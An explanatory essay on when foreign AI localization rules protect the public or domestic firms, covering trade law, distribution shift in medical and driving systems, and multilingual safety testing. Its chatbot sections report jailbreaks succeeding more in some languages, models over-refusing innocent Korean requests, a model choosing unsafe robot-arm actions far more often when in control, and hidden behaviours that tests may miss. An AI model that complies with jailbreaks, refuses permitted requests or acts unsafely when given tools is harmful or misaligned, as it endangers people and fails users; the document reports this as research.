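# Local safety requirements for foreign AI: how to tell protection of the public from protection of domestic firms

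## What do governments demand of foreign AI, and why are their motives in doubt?

A localization requirement is a rule that lets a foreign product into a market only if its supplier does something in the importing country or with data from it. Governments have long written such rules for cars, medicines and food, and they now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. A foreign developer may have to test its system locally, adapt it to local data, keep users' data on servers inside the country, or set up a local company. Governments usually say these rules protect the public. Foreign suppliers often suspect that they protect domestic firms, and a single rule can do both.

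If a driving system trained on roads where traffic keeps right is brought to a country where traffic keeps left, a regulator who requires a road test before the cars carry passengers is responding to a real hazard, and the test measures it. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is in roughly this position in Tokyo. Before the company's first trials abroad, *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Set for Testing in Japan* (Hope, 2024) quoted its plan for the system to "learn and adapt to left-hand traffic". By September 2026, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, its cars were driving themselves around the city under the supervision of trained crew from the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu. Waymo plans to offer driverless rides in 2027 if national and local authorities approve and its own validation succeeds.

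A government could require developers to train any chatbot they offer in the country on domestic servers. Users would notice no difference in the chatbot's answers, because the same data and training program would produce much the same chatbot on a server abroad. Any safety case for the rule has to rest on something else, such as who can access the data.

Russia favours domestic models but still allows foreign ones. Its law on large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other software, took effect on 1 September 2026 and creates two privileged statuses, "sovereign" and "national". According to Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, a model qualifies only if a Russian company developed it, if Russian-owned data centres in Russia generate and store its answers, and if it passes an assessment against Russian law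 and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The data-centre rule does not restrict where the model is trained. From March 2027, the government may reserve certain uses for models with a Russian status, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. Information systems whose models are already running by then have until September 2032 to switch, provided that their data stay in Russia.

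### What a rule asks for, and what it turns on

Localization requirements ask for five kinds of thing, often in combination.

| Requirement | What the supplier must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Pass a test held in the importing country, run by its bodies, or run on its data | A supervised trial on Tokyo's streets |
| Representative local data | Train or test on data that resemble the people, language or environment where the system will be used, wherever the data are stored | Driving records from narrow Tokyo lanes |
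| Data residency | Store or process data on servers inside the country, whatever the data describe | Russia's rule on users' queries |
| Retraining | Change the model's parameters by further training, instead of adding filters or settings around it | Further training of a driving model on left-hand traffic |
| Local legal entity | Set up a company, or appoint a representative, in the country | South Korea's rule on domestic representatives |

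The burden varies widely within a row. South Korea's AI law requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a representative who answers the government's inquiries. Providers that don't can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), although an official told Digital Today that the government has postponed the penalties while keeping the duty. Russia asks for much more. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a control test under which Russian citizens or public bodies must hold more than 50% of the votes in the developer.

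What an official has to check matters at least as much. Some rules concern the system's behaviour, such as whether the car keeps left and gives way correctly, whoever built it. Others concern where the work is done or the supplier's nationality. A demand for "local testing" can belong to any of these groups, depending on its wording. Asia Business Daily's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan* reported that Waymo also planned trials on an American course that simulates Japan's left-hand traffic. A regulator who wanted evidence about left-hand driving could give those results some weight, though a test course doesn't reproduce a crowded Tokyo street well. If the rule required a test in Japan, the American results would not count, however good they were.

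Nationality is the criterion least related to how a model behaves, as the Russian law shows. Several Russian models are built on Qwen, a family of openly licensed Chinese models; Kuteynikov and Popovets name products of Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS. The "national" status allows foreign components under an open licence, so a Russian company can seek it for a model that it built on Qwen, but Qwen's Chinese developer cannot seek it for the original, even if the two models give the same answers.

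### When a burden on foreign firms is protectionism

Strict rules often cost foreign firms more than domestic ones, so a definition of protectionism has to separate the excusable cases from the rest. Sykes (1999), in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, defines regulatory protectionism as a cost disadvantage that a regulation places on foreign firms, either by discriminating against them or by burdening them in a way that is "unnecessary to the attainment of some genuine, nonprotectionist regulatory objective". The disadvantage can come from the rule itself or from the procedure for checking compliance. Such protectionism "need not be deliberate", because regulators may not notice how their rules affect trade.

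Sykes's plainest example is a drug regulator that requires more clinical trials from foreign manufacturers than from domestic ones, with no health reason for the difference. But a rule can also protect domestic firms while treating everyone alike on paper. A government might require a type of airbag that only domestic factories make, though foreign types are just as safe. Or it might send all products to one laboratory that quietly processes domestic goods faster.

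Sykes contrasts these with a country that wants cleaner air than its neighbours and imposes strict emission limits on every car. Foreign makers who sell few cars there pay more per car to comply because they spread the cost over fewer sales. The rule has a protective effect, but it is not protectionism if it applies to everyone and no lighter measure would achieve the same air quality. The same reasoning applies to the road test for a driving system, as long as a domestic company that had trained its cars abroad would also have to take it.

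Sykes also explains why economists dislike this form of protection more than a tariff. In the article's thought experiment, a government makes each foreign supplier pay an agent to sit on a flagpole for an hour and cluck like a chicken for every unit sold. If the world price is $100, the clucking costs $10 per unit, and a million units are still imported, the domestic price rises to $110 and domestic producers gain as much as they would from a $10 tariff. But a tariff would also raise $10 million for the treasury, whereas the flagpole rule spends that money on useless work. The waste is a little smaller if the agents earn more than they could elsewhere. An unnecessary test or local office has the same effects.

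### Over-regulation without ill will

A government can overregulate imports even if none of its officials wants to help a domestic firm. One reason is that part of the cost may fall on people abroad, who can't vote in its elections. Suppose a local test adds $10 to the cost of each unit of a foreign product and gives users extra safety worth $7. If the supplier passes on the whole $10, the importing country pays $10 for a benefit of $7, and a government that cares about its citizens will reject the test. But if the market is large enough that the supplier has to absorb $4 to keep its customers, the country pays only $6 for the same benefit. Its government then adopts the test, although the two countries together lose $3 on every unit.

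This effect depends on the size of the market. In a small market that takes the world price as given, domestic buyers pay the full cost. Sykes assumes such a market in his diagram for simplicity. Earlier formal models pointed to a race to the bottom in regulation, yet WTO disputes centre on complaints that rules are too strict. *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* (Staiger and Sykes, 2009) explains this mismatch by the way trade policy shifts costs between countries.

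A test that costs more than its benefits are worth is still not protectionist in Sykes's sense if it treats foreign and domestic firms alike and no less burdensome measure would provide the $7 benefit. Sykes argues that trade agreements leave such cases to bargaining between governments because politicians would not let a tribunal weigh costs and benefits for them.

Regulators can impose needless requirements on foreign firms out of ignorance. They hear much less from firms abroad than from those around them, partly because foreign firms may have to translate the draft rule and find out which agency wrote it. As a result, nobody may tell the regulator that a foreign laboratory already runs an equivalent test. Sykes interprets the WTO's requirements that governments publish drafts and invite comments as a remedy for this problem.

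Trade agreements add to the temptation to protect domestic firms through regulation. A government with a free choice would protect an industry with a tariff, which brings in revenue. Once it has agreed to cap its tariffs, regulation is one of the few tools left, and firms that compete with imports have good reason to ask for it. This is why exporters tend to distrust a new safety rule even when it is meant to protect the public.

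### Reading the motive

Governments rarely have a single reason. The explanatory note to the Russian law, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) summarizes it, lists faster development of AI, technological independence, the safety of individuals and the state, and a more innovative economy. Britain's plan for computing infrastructure similarly favours facilities on British soil for resilience and the protection of sensitive data, but also for competitive advantage and jobs. Omaar, in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, takes this mix as proof that both halves are protectionism, including the milder wish to set the terms on which foreign AI operates. By Sykes's definition, that conclusion is premature. An industrial motive alongside a security motive does not show that a measure exceeds what security needs, so someone still has to examine the measure.

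Supporters of a rule may also have different motives. The Cato Institute, a think tank that argues for free trade, describes coalitions of social activists and commercial interests that back the same import restriction for different reasons. Another possible motive is political control. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers at Freedom House, reports that China and Vietnam require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the party line on sensitive topics. Such a rule need not favour any domestic firm, and it is hardly a safety rule in the way that a road safety standard is.

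Officials have little incentive to clarify their motives. Sykes suspects that most would rather "maintain the illusion that regulation is undertaken solely for high-minded reasons". One indirect way to look for protectionism is to compare how strictly a government regulates similar risks in different industries, and to suspect rules that are strict only where imports dominate. Sykes (2017) found such comparisons largely unhelpful for identifying protectionism in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*.

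It therefore helps to separate three tests. The test of intent concerns what the makers of a rule wanted, and its evidence includes speeches, explanatory notes and records of who lobbied. The test of effect is whether the rule burdens foreign suppliers more than domestic ones. The test of design is whether the rule's terms fit its stated aim, which depends on whom it covers and exempts, what evidence it accepts, and whether a less burdensome rule would achieve the same aim.

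A rule's effects are easier to observe than its intent, but they can mislead in both directions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose where their training data came from. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, sees no discriminatory purpose in this requirement but expects some to perceive discrimination, because most of the models concerned are American or Chinese. Conversely, a data residency rule meant to favour local cloud companies may leave fewer of them, because compliance is expensive and, as Aaronson notes, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost more easily than others.

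Design has the advantage that an outsider can study it in the text, provision by provision. In the Russian law, for example, the ownership of the data centre is at least relevant if the worry is that a foreign power might reach into state information systems. The law also lets developers train on publicly available copyrighted works, apparently without payment, and Denuo notes that this applies only to models with a Russian status. That makes a Russian model cheaper to build, but it is hard to see how it makes anyone safer.

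### Building at home, hampering abroad

Governments often pursue industrial aims openly and lawfully. Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University, separates policies that nurture a country's own AI from policies that make it harder for other countries to develop theirs. The European Union opens supercomputers to European start-ups. Excluding foreigners may distort trade, but the programme is meant to help Europeans. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, investment and bulk data on Americans, and Aaronson knows of no other case in which one country denied another so many of the inputs to a product. In 2022 China issued a directive, known as Document 79, requiring state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

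Regulation can blur the distinction between helping domestic developers and handicapping foreign ones, since a localization requirement can do the first by doing the second. Aaronson acknowledges that governments may discriminate "with or without direct intent". She also writes that most countries had not adopted AI nationalist policies, and that those that had were mainly rich and already strong in AI.

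Smaller countries reply, as Aaronson reports, that dependence on foreign suppliers is itself a risk. The Dutch government has warned of "strategic dependencies" on the American firms that control data, computing power and the capacity to develop AI. Advisers in Australia voiced a similar concern. In a government study that Omaar quotes, British companies feared trade disputes, loss of access to cloud services and the prices the large providers might set.

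These are serious worries about supply. They are reasons to keep a second supplier or the ability to switch, but a road test doesn't address them. A national label doesn't remove the dependence either. According to Just Security, many "sovereign" projects still run on equipment or services from American and Chinese companies. Russia's models depend on foreign chips as well as on Qwen.

### The vocabulary of trade law

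When governments object to each other's rules, they argue in terms set by World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds detail on product rules and testing.

National treatment means that a government must treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic ones. Most-favoured-nation treatment means that it must not favour one foreign country's products over another's, so a country that waives a test for products from one WTO member must waive it for like products from the others. A test that only imports have to pass would conflict with national treatment, and a test that only Chinese imports have to pass would conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment. Sykes finds it very hard to imagine a principled reason for holding only foreign goods to a higher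 standard, but allows for rare exceptions, such as a ban on British cattle while mad cow disease was confined to Britain.

A technical regulation is a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics or how it is made, whereas a "standard" in the treaties is voluntary. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product complies. The TBT Agreement sets rules for both technical regulations and conformity assessment. For example, governments must process imports as quickly as domestic goods and may not place test facilities where they disadvantage imports.

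A measure that breaks a GATT rule can still be lawful under Article XX, which contains general exceptions for measures that serve listed aims, such as protecting human life and health. Under the article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, a government must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

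## When does an AI system that is safe in one country become unsafe in another?

Under the chapeau, much depends on whether the same conditions prevail in two countries. Researchers can partly measure this for an AI system. They call it distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which its developers built or tested it.

Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, y the right answer for it, and f(x) the system's output. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) puts a number on the harm that follows when the output is f(x) and the right answer is y. The expected harm in country c is the average loss over local conditions:

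H_c = Σ_x p_c(x) · L_c(x), where L_c(x) = Σ_y p_c(y | x) · ℓ(y, f(x))

Here p_c(x) is the share of local cases with input x, and p_c(y | x) is how often y is the right answer for that input. The system f is the same in both countries, so as long as each kind of error does equal harm in both, any difference in expected harm comes from these two local terms. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the difference between two settings, 0 and 1, accordingly:

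H_1 − H_0 = Σ_x [p_1(x) − p_0(x)] · L_0(x) + Σ_x p_1(x) · [L_1(x) − L_0(x)]

The first sum is the effect of different inputs, or covariate shift. Suppose a skin-cancer tool errs on 5% of images of lighter skin and 15% of images of darker skin. Its overall error rate is 7% in a country where a fifth of patients have darker skin and 13% where four fifths do, although it handles each image the same way in both. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a real example of such a gap, a 2025 test on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses in which ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate for melanoma on darker skin. A developer with enough images of both kinds could measure the two error rates at home, so the importing country would only have to supply its mix of patients.

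An AI system that is safe in one country can become unsafe in another when the same input has a different right answer there, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls concept shift. Differences in law and medical practice have this effect. One example comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), which put potentially harmful requests to chatbots in ten languages. Canada's AI safety institute found that a prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse, because T. S. Eliot died in 1965 and his copyrights expired in Canada in 2016. In a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death, his copyrights last until the end of 2035.

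Base rates can differ too. If tuberculosis is more common in one country than in another, but the X-rays of ill people look alike in both, the same system will process more suspicious X-rays in the country with more tuberculosis, and each one is more likely to come from someone who is ill.

### One screening tool, two countries

A screening tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of the people who are ill and 10% of those who are healthy. Suppose 10% of the people screened are ill in one country and 1% in another.

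| Per 1,000 people screened | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

The tool makes 100 errors per 1,000 people in both countries, so a regulator who looked only at accuracy would see no difference. But it finds one patient for every needless follow-up in the first country and one for every eleven in the second. If the follow-up is a biopsy, the tool could do more harm than good in the second country. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99% there for 50% of the people it flags to be ill, as in the first country, assuming it misses no more patients than it does now.

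A health ministry can do this calculation with foreign test results and a local figure for how common the disease is. It needs a new trial only if it doubts that the sensitivity and specificity hold for local patients.

Most screening tools produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as positive. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Among 52,835 people screened in Uganda, they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and cut specificity to 83.6%. These estimates depend on an assumption about how many people with very low scores had tuberculosis, because nobody tested their sputum. If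 three times as many had it as the researchers assumed, sensitivity at the maker's threshold would be 65.6%.

The World Health Organization recommends calibrating tuberculosis screening software for each population, because the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. In data from Uganda, tuberculosis was four times as common among the men as among the women, so a man with a score of 0.52 was about as likely to have it as a woman with a score of 0.81. The best threshold also depends on the budget, since a lower threshold finds more patients but requires more confirmatory tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* therefore treats the threshold as a decision for each health programme.

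### Medical AI in new hospitals

Medical AI usually loses some accuracy when it is used outside the hospitals where it was developed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six systems, and all did somewhat worse on outside data, often because they raised more false alarms. A larger review of 89 studies, cited in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, put the median fall in AUC at about 0.03. This is a small loss, since AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Yet specificity fell by as much as 24 percentage points. A system can still rank patients well while its old threshold produces far too many false alarms.

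This happened to Google's mammography system in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of the system. The first used the mammograms of 115,973 women whom five British services had screened in 2015 and 2016. The system caught 54% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, against 44% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. In the second test, in 2023, it ran at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. At the two services that run those sites, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further examination, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

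The system still ranked women as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both phases on a comparable measure. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They traced the problem to differences between the 2016 data used to set the original threshold and the women and images of 2023. Recall rates also varied with the scanner. In the older data, the system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model by the same manufacturer.

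*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports worse results from another British programme, where the AI recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's preset threshold. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the scanners.

Safety is a strong reason to check such a system on local images before doctors rely on it, much as drug regulators sometimes ask for a small bridging study. But national borders are a poor guide to where the problem will occur. The shift in London happened over time, and the recall rate in the other programme jumped after an upgrade to scanners already in use there. A British developer who had set a threshold on the 2016 images would have had the same problem. A calibration rule that covered only foreign suppliers would therefore miss part of the hazard, and a single test at market entry would not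 have caught the effect of the upgrade.

### Driving systems in new cities

Traffic rules and road layouts can change abruptly at a border, and some driving systems perform badly when they do. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, the part of the system that chooses the car's path, to imitate human drivers in 3,200 scenes from Boston. They then tested it in simulated nine-second scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal 42% of the time, left the road in 36% of the scenes and collided in about 4%. When the researchers moved a Singapore policy to Boston, it still kept left, and in one scene two of the cars it controlled met head-on.

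A policy that imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes reached its goal only 55% of the time, partly because imitation needs far more examples. The Boston policy's success rate rose to between 87% and 94% after it practised in simulation on Singapore's map, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. Adding such recordings brought only a modest further gain. These percentages help compare policies, but they don't measure safety on real roads. Even a replay of what the human drivers had done scored only 88% in this simulator.

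A driving system can move to a country that drives on the other side of the road without failing. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by trial and error in simulation, randomly varying the vehicles and traffic between episodes. A policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, on a measure of how closely its driving resembled human driving. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Wu and colleagues conclude that their policies learned to follow the lanes in front of them instead of a fixed side of the road.

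Both simulators give the policy the positions of lanes and other vehicles, so neither study tests whether cameras would recognize a Singapore road sign. *RoCA* (2025) studied systems that plan from sensor data and found that the training method made a difference there too. Adding a component trained only on Boston data cut one system's collision rate in Singapore from 0.114% to 0.096%. Wang and colleagues also warn that a map does not capture local driving culture, and their measure did not directly assess drivers' use of horns and courtesy gestures.

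A supervised trial such as Waymo's in Tokyo can reveal problems with perception and local driving customs that these simulations leave out. The case for requiring a supplier to train on local driving records is weaker. Some systems may need those records, but a regulator can find out whether the car drives properly without prescribing how it was trained.

### Chatbots in other languages

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training is in English. In late 2023, a test of GPT-4 in less widely used languages got harmful answers 79% of the time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) contrasts that figure with its own test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 (about 9%) to the 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili,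 Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The models and methods differ, so the two figures don't measure progress precisely, but the gap between English and the other languages is much smaller in the newer test.

The joint exercise by the AI safety institutes used more languages and more human judgement. Government testers from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore, translated over 6,000 prompts into nine languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose answers native speakers then judged. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. For at least one of the models, only about half of the answers to these prompts were acceptable in Japanese,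 Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the answers in English were worse than those in other languages.

Native speakers were essential for grading the answers. A third AI model also graded them, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

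The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science needed local knowledge of language and culture for its tests, but not a test site in every country. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while institutes elsewhere translated prompts and judged answers. Japan and Australia repeated the runs for Japanese and Mandarin to see how much the computing environment mattered.

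Under this arrangement, countries that don't run the models can't easily choose what to test or repeat a result they doubt. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the lead institutes always ran the models in the network's three published joint exercises. Kenya supplied translations, judgements and later whole test tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. This lack of control may be a good reason to build a national laboratory, but it doesn't show that chatbots behave differently in Kenya.

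Newer models vary widely in how well their safety holds up across languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score both in English and across four languages. The twelve models with less than perfect scores lost an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the three languages besides English were included, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.12. The same Gemini model did even worse in *LSR* (2026), refusing about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. That test used only 14 prompts, so its figures are imprecise. Separate filters that screen a chatbot's traffic also have trouble with African languages. Nearly half of those tested in *AfriGuard* (2026) scored 53.1% or less on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

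Some models are less safe in English than in other languages, so not every other language needs extra protection. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial models. English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the configurations. Versions of Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained very little of this difference.

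Most of these tests translate a request without changing its scenario. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and scenario separately, using 1,235 tasks on subjects such as terrorism and chemical weapons. The requests are in English or Korean, and many have versions with American or Korean institutions and places. When the requests contained jailbreak tricks, the 14 models' harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, on a 100-point scale, and another 4 points lower with Korean content. But the tricks had been refined on American models and may have worked less well in translation. Without the tricks, the closed commercial models still complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6 points more often. Some models also refused up to twice as many innocent requests in Korean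 as in English.

A regulator therefore can't predict from the language alone whether a chatbot will be more or less safe, and can't learn much about one model by testing another. This is a fair argument for testing in the languages local people use. The test should include harmless requests, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything in Korean would look perfectly safe.

### Hazards that travel with the model

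Location matters much less for some of the most serious hazards. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network depends mostly on what it learned in training. The same is largely true of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A copy of the model has the same abilities in Seoul as in São Paulo, so a competent test in either city is informative in both. A country that repeats the test gets a second opinion, which may be worth having, but learns little about its own conditions.

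The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and hacking risks, warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do if the relevant technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. Safeguards can also be weaker outside English. But an attacker can type in any language from anywhere, so if a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, Canada is exposed as well as Kenya. The remedy is to test in more languages, and one laboratory with the right speakers can do that for many countries.

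Local institutions can change how much harm a dangerous answer does. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where an answer that is low-risk elsewhere might give an attacker real help. This increases the loss in the formula above. The importing country's own experts are best placed to judge this, but they could do so by reading the answers from a test run abroad.

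An AI system that is safe in one country can become unsafe in another if it is deployed differently there. *SayDo* (2026) asked six models what an imagined robot should do in hazardous situations, then let the same models control a simulated robot arm. The models chose the unsafe action 14% of the time in conversation and 47% of the time when controlling the arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, one of which, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The closed models as a group showed no measurable change. Chat test results from one country would have greatly understated the risk of using the DeepSeek model to control a robot, whether in another country or in the same one.

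A test result applies to a particular version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. If a supplier changes the filters, connects the model to new equipment or retrains it for a new market, the original test covers only part of the new product. Ordinary testing may also miss hidden behaviours, including some that appear only in a particular country or language. A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence for other countries than a test that finds none, because testers who find nothing may not have looked in the right place.

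How much a local requirement can add depends on the hazard it addresses.

| Hazard | How far it varies with place | What local evidence would add |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Little, for the same version and safeguards | Prompts in more languages; expert advice on local weak points |
| Loss of control | Little, if the system has the same tools and permissions | A check that the local deployment matches the one tested |
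| Harmful answers in a local language | Moderately, and in either direction depending on the model | Prompts and judgements from native speakers, wherever the model runs |
| Wrong advice on law or medical practice | Strongly | Local experts' view of the right answer |
| Misread medical images | Moderately to strongly, with patients, scanners and time | A trial on local images, with new checks after equipment changes |
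| Too many false alarms in screening | Strongly, with how common the disease is | A local prevalence figure and a threshold that suits it |
| Driving errors | Strongly for some systems and hardly at all for others | Local maps and rules; a supervised trial on local roads |

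## Which trade rules cover a foreign AI system, and who enforces them?

Which WTO rules apply to an AI system depends mainly on whether it enters a country as part of a good, as a service or as a government purchase, not on how dangerous it is. The treaties never mention AI, and the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) reported that no government had yet brought a dispute over an AI measure, so lawyers have to reason from older cases. In one, China argued that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings did not extend to electronic distribution. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, ruled that the promise covered electronic distribution whether or not it was technically possible when China made the promise.

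### AI inside a car or medical device

A car with a built-in driving system is a good, so the GATT and the TBT Agreement apply. The Appellate Body treats a rule as a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for that product and is mandatory (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). A rule that every new car must brake for pedestrians at night meets all three conditions. The braking test is a conformity assessment, a term that one panel read broadly, to include auditing and certification.

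It is less clear whether the TBT Agreement covers rules about how a developer built the system. The agreement covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics, and in a dispute over seal products the Appellate Body declined to say exactly where that limit lies. A rule that a driving system's training data must include local road signs is probably covered, because it affects what the system recognizes. A rule that training must take place on local servers probably falls outside the agreement, but it would still have to comply with national treatment under the GATT, which covers any requirement affecting the sale of imported goods.

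Many of these products also depend on services, such as live data from the manufacturer's servers. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) warns that this mix of goods and services can make it harder to decide how to assess compliance.

### A chatbot reached over the internet

A person who uses a chatbot hosted in another country is receiving a service from abroad, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies, whatever technology delivers the service. Most-favoured-nation treatment covers nearly all services. National treatment and market access, which rules out quotas and similar limits on supply, apply only in the sectors that each government has listed in its schedule of commitments, and subject to any conditions it wrote there. According to the WTO, 84 of the 141 schedules include computer services, and only 53 cover that whole sector.

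Matsushita and Iino describe a dispute over online betting as the first precedent on services supplied across borders. Antigua complained in 2003 that American federal laws kept its betting sites out of the United States. In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), usually called *US – Gambling*, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the American schedule of commitments covered gambling, although the United States denied this. It also ruled that a ban amounts to a quota of zero.

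The GATS has general exceptions much like the GATT's, including ones for public morals, public order and health. The panel had rejected the American defence because the United States had not first consulted Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed and accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. But another federal statute appeared to let American companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied to them too. The defence therefore failed under the chapeau, which is nearly the same as the GATT's. *The WTO Internet Gambling Dispute* notes that both governments claimed victory.

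By the same reasoning, a government might defend a ban on chatbots that pose as therapists, even if it had promised to open that market. It would struggle to defend the ban if domestic chatbots could still pose as therapists.

### Downloadable model weights

WTO members have discussed since 1998 whether downloaded software is a good or a service, but they have not settled the question. The same question arises for model weights, the file of parameters a user needs to run a model. If weights are a good, a Russian rule that reserved some private uses for Russian models would raise a national treatment issue under the GATT, because it would exclude the original Qwen but admit Russian models built on it. If weights are a service, whether the rule is allowed would depend on Russia's schedule of services commitments.

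Governments have notified AI rules to the TBT Committee even though it is unsettled whether the agreement it oversees, which covers goods, applies to AI software. The European Union notified its draft AI Act, which also covered software that is not built into any physical product. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. These notifications show what governments are willing to discuss in the committee, but they do not bind a panel, and da Fonseca Azevedo expects that a dispute could force a panel to decide the question.

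### AI bought by a government

Governments have much more freedom when they buy AI for their own use. The national treatment rules of the GATT and GATS exempt such purchases, and the TBT Agreement exempts the specifications that public bodies write for them. A ministry can therefore insist on a domestic chatbot for its staff unless its government has promised otherwise.

The main trade rules on government purchases are in the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it, and only for the purchases they have agreed to cover. The United States, the European Union and Japan belong to it, but China and Russia do not. Its members may not discriminate against each other's suppliers in covered purchases and must, where appropriate, specify what a product has to do rather than how it is designed.

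The scope of the exemption is less clear. The GATT limits it to goods that government agencies buy for governmental purposes and not for commercial resale. A tax office's chatbot fits that description, but a state-owned bank's software may not. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption fully covers China's Document 79, which requires state-owned companies to replace foreign software.

### The same software under different rules

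Suppose a company sells a program that looks for cancer in mammograms. If the program is built into a scanner, the TBT Agreement applies in every WTO country, and the importing government may not discriminate against it or impose a test that restricts trade more than necessary. If hospitals send their images to the same program on a foreign server, the GATS applies. A government that has made no commitment on the relevant service may block the program or favour a domestic one, as long as it treats foreign countries alike.

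WTO members have made commitments in only about a third of services subsectors on average. In the subsectors that use AI most, 56% of high-income members have promised market access for services from abroad, against 16% of low-income members, according to the WTO. The GATS also has fewer rules on standards and testing. To reduce this gap, 72 governments have accepted extra obligations on licensing and technical standards for services, which took effect in February 2024. Regional trade agreements add some rules on data and source code, but only 2% of these agreements mention AI explicitly.

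A supplier can therefore lose protection by moving its software from a device to the cloud, even if the risk to patients is the same. A government that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to describe its rule as covering services.

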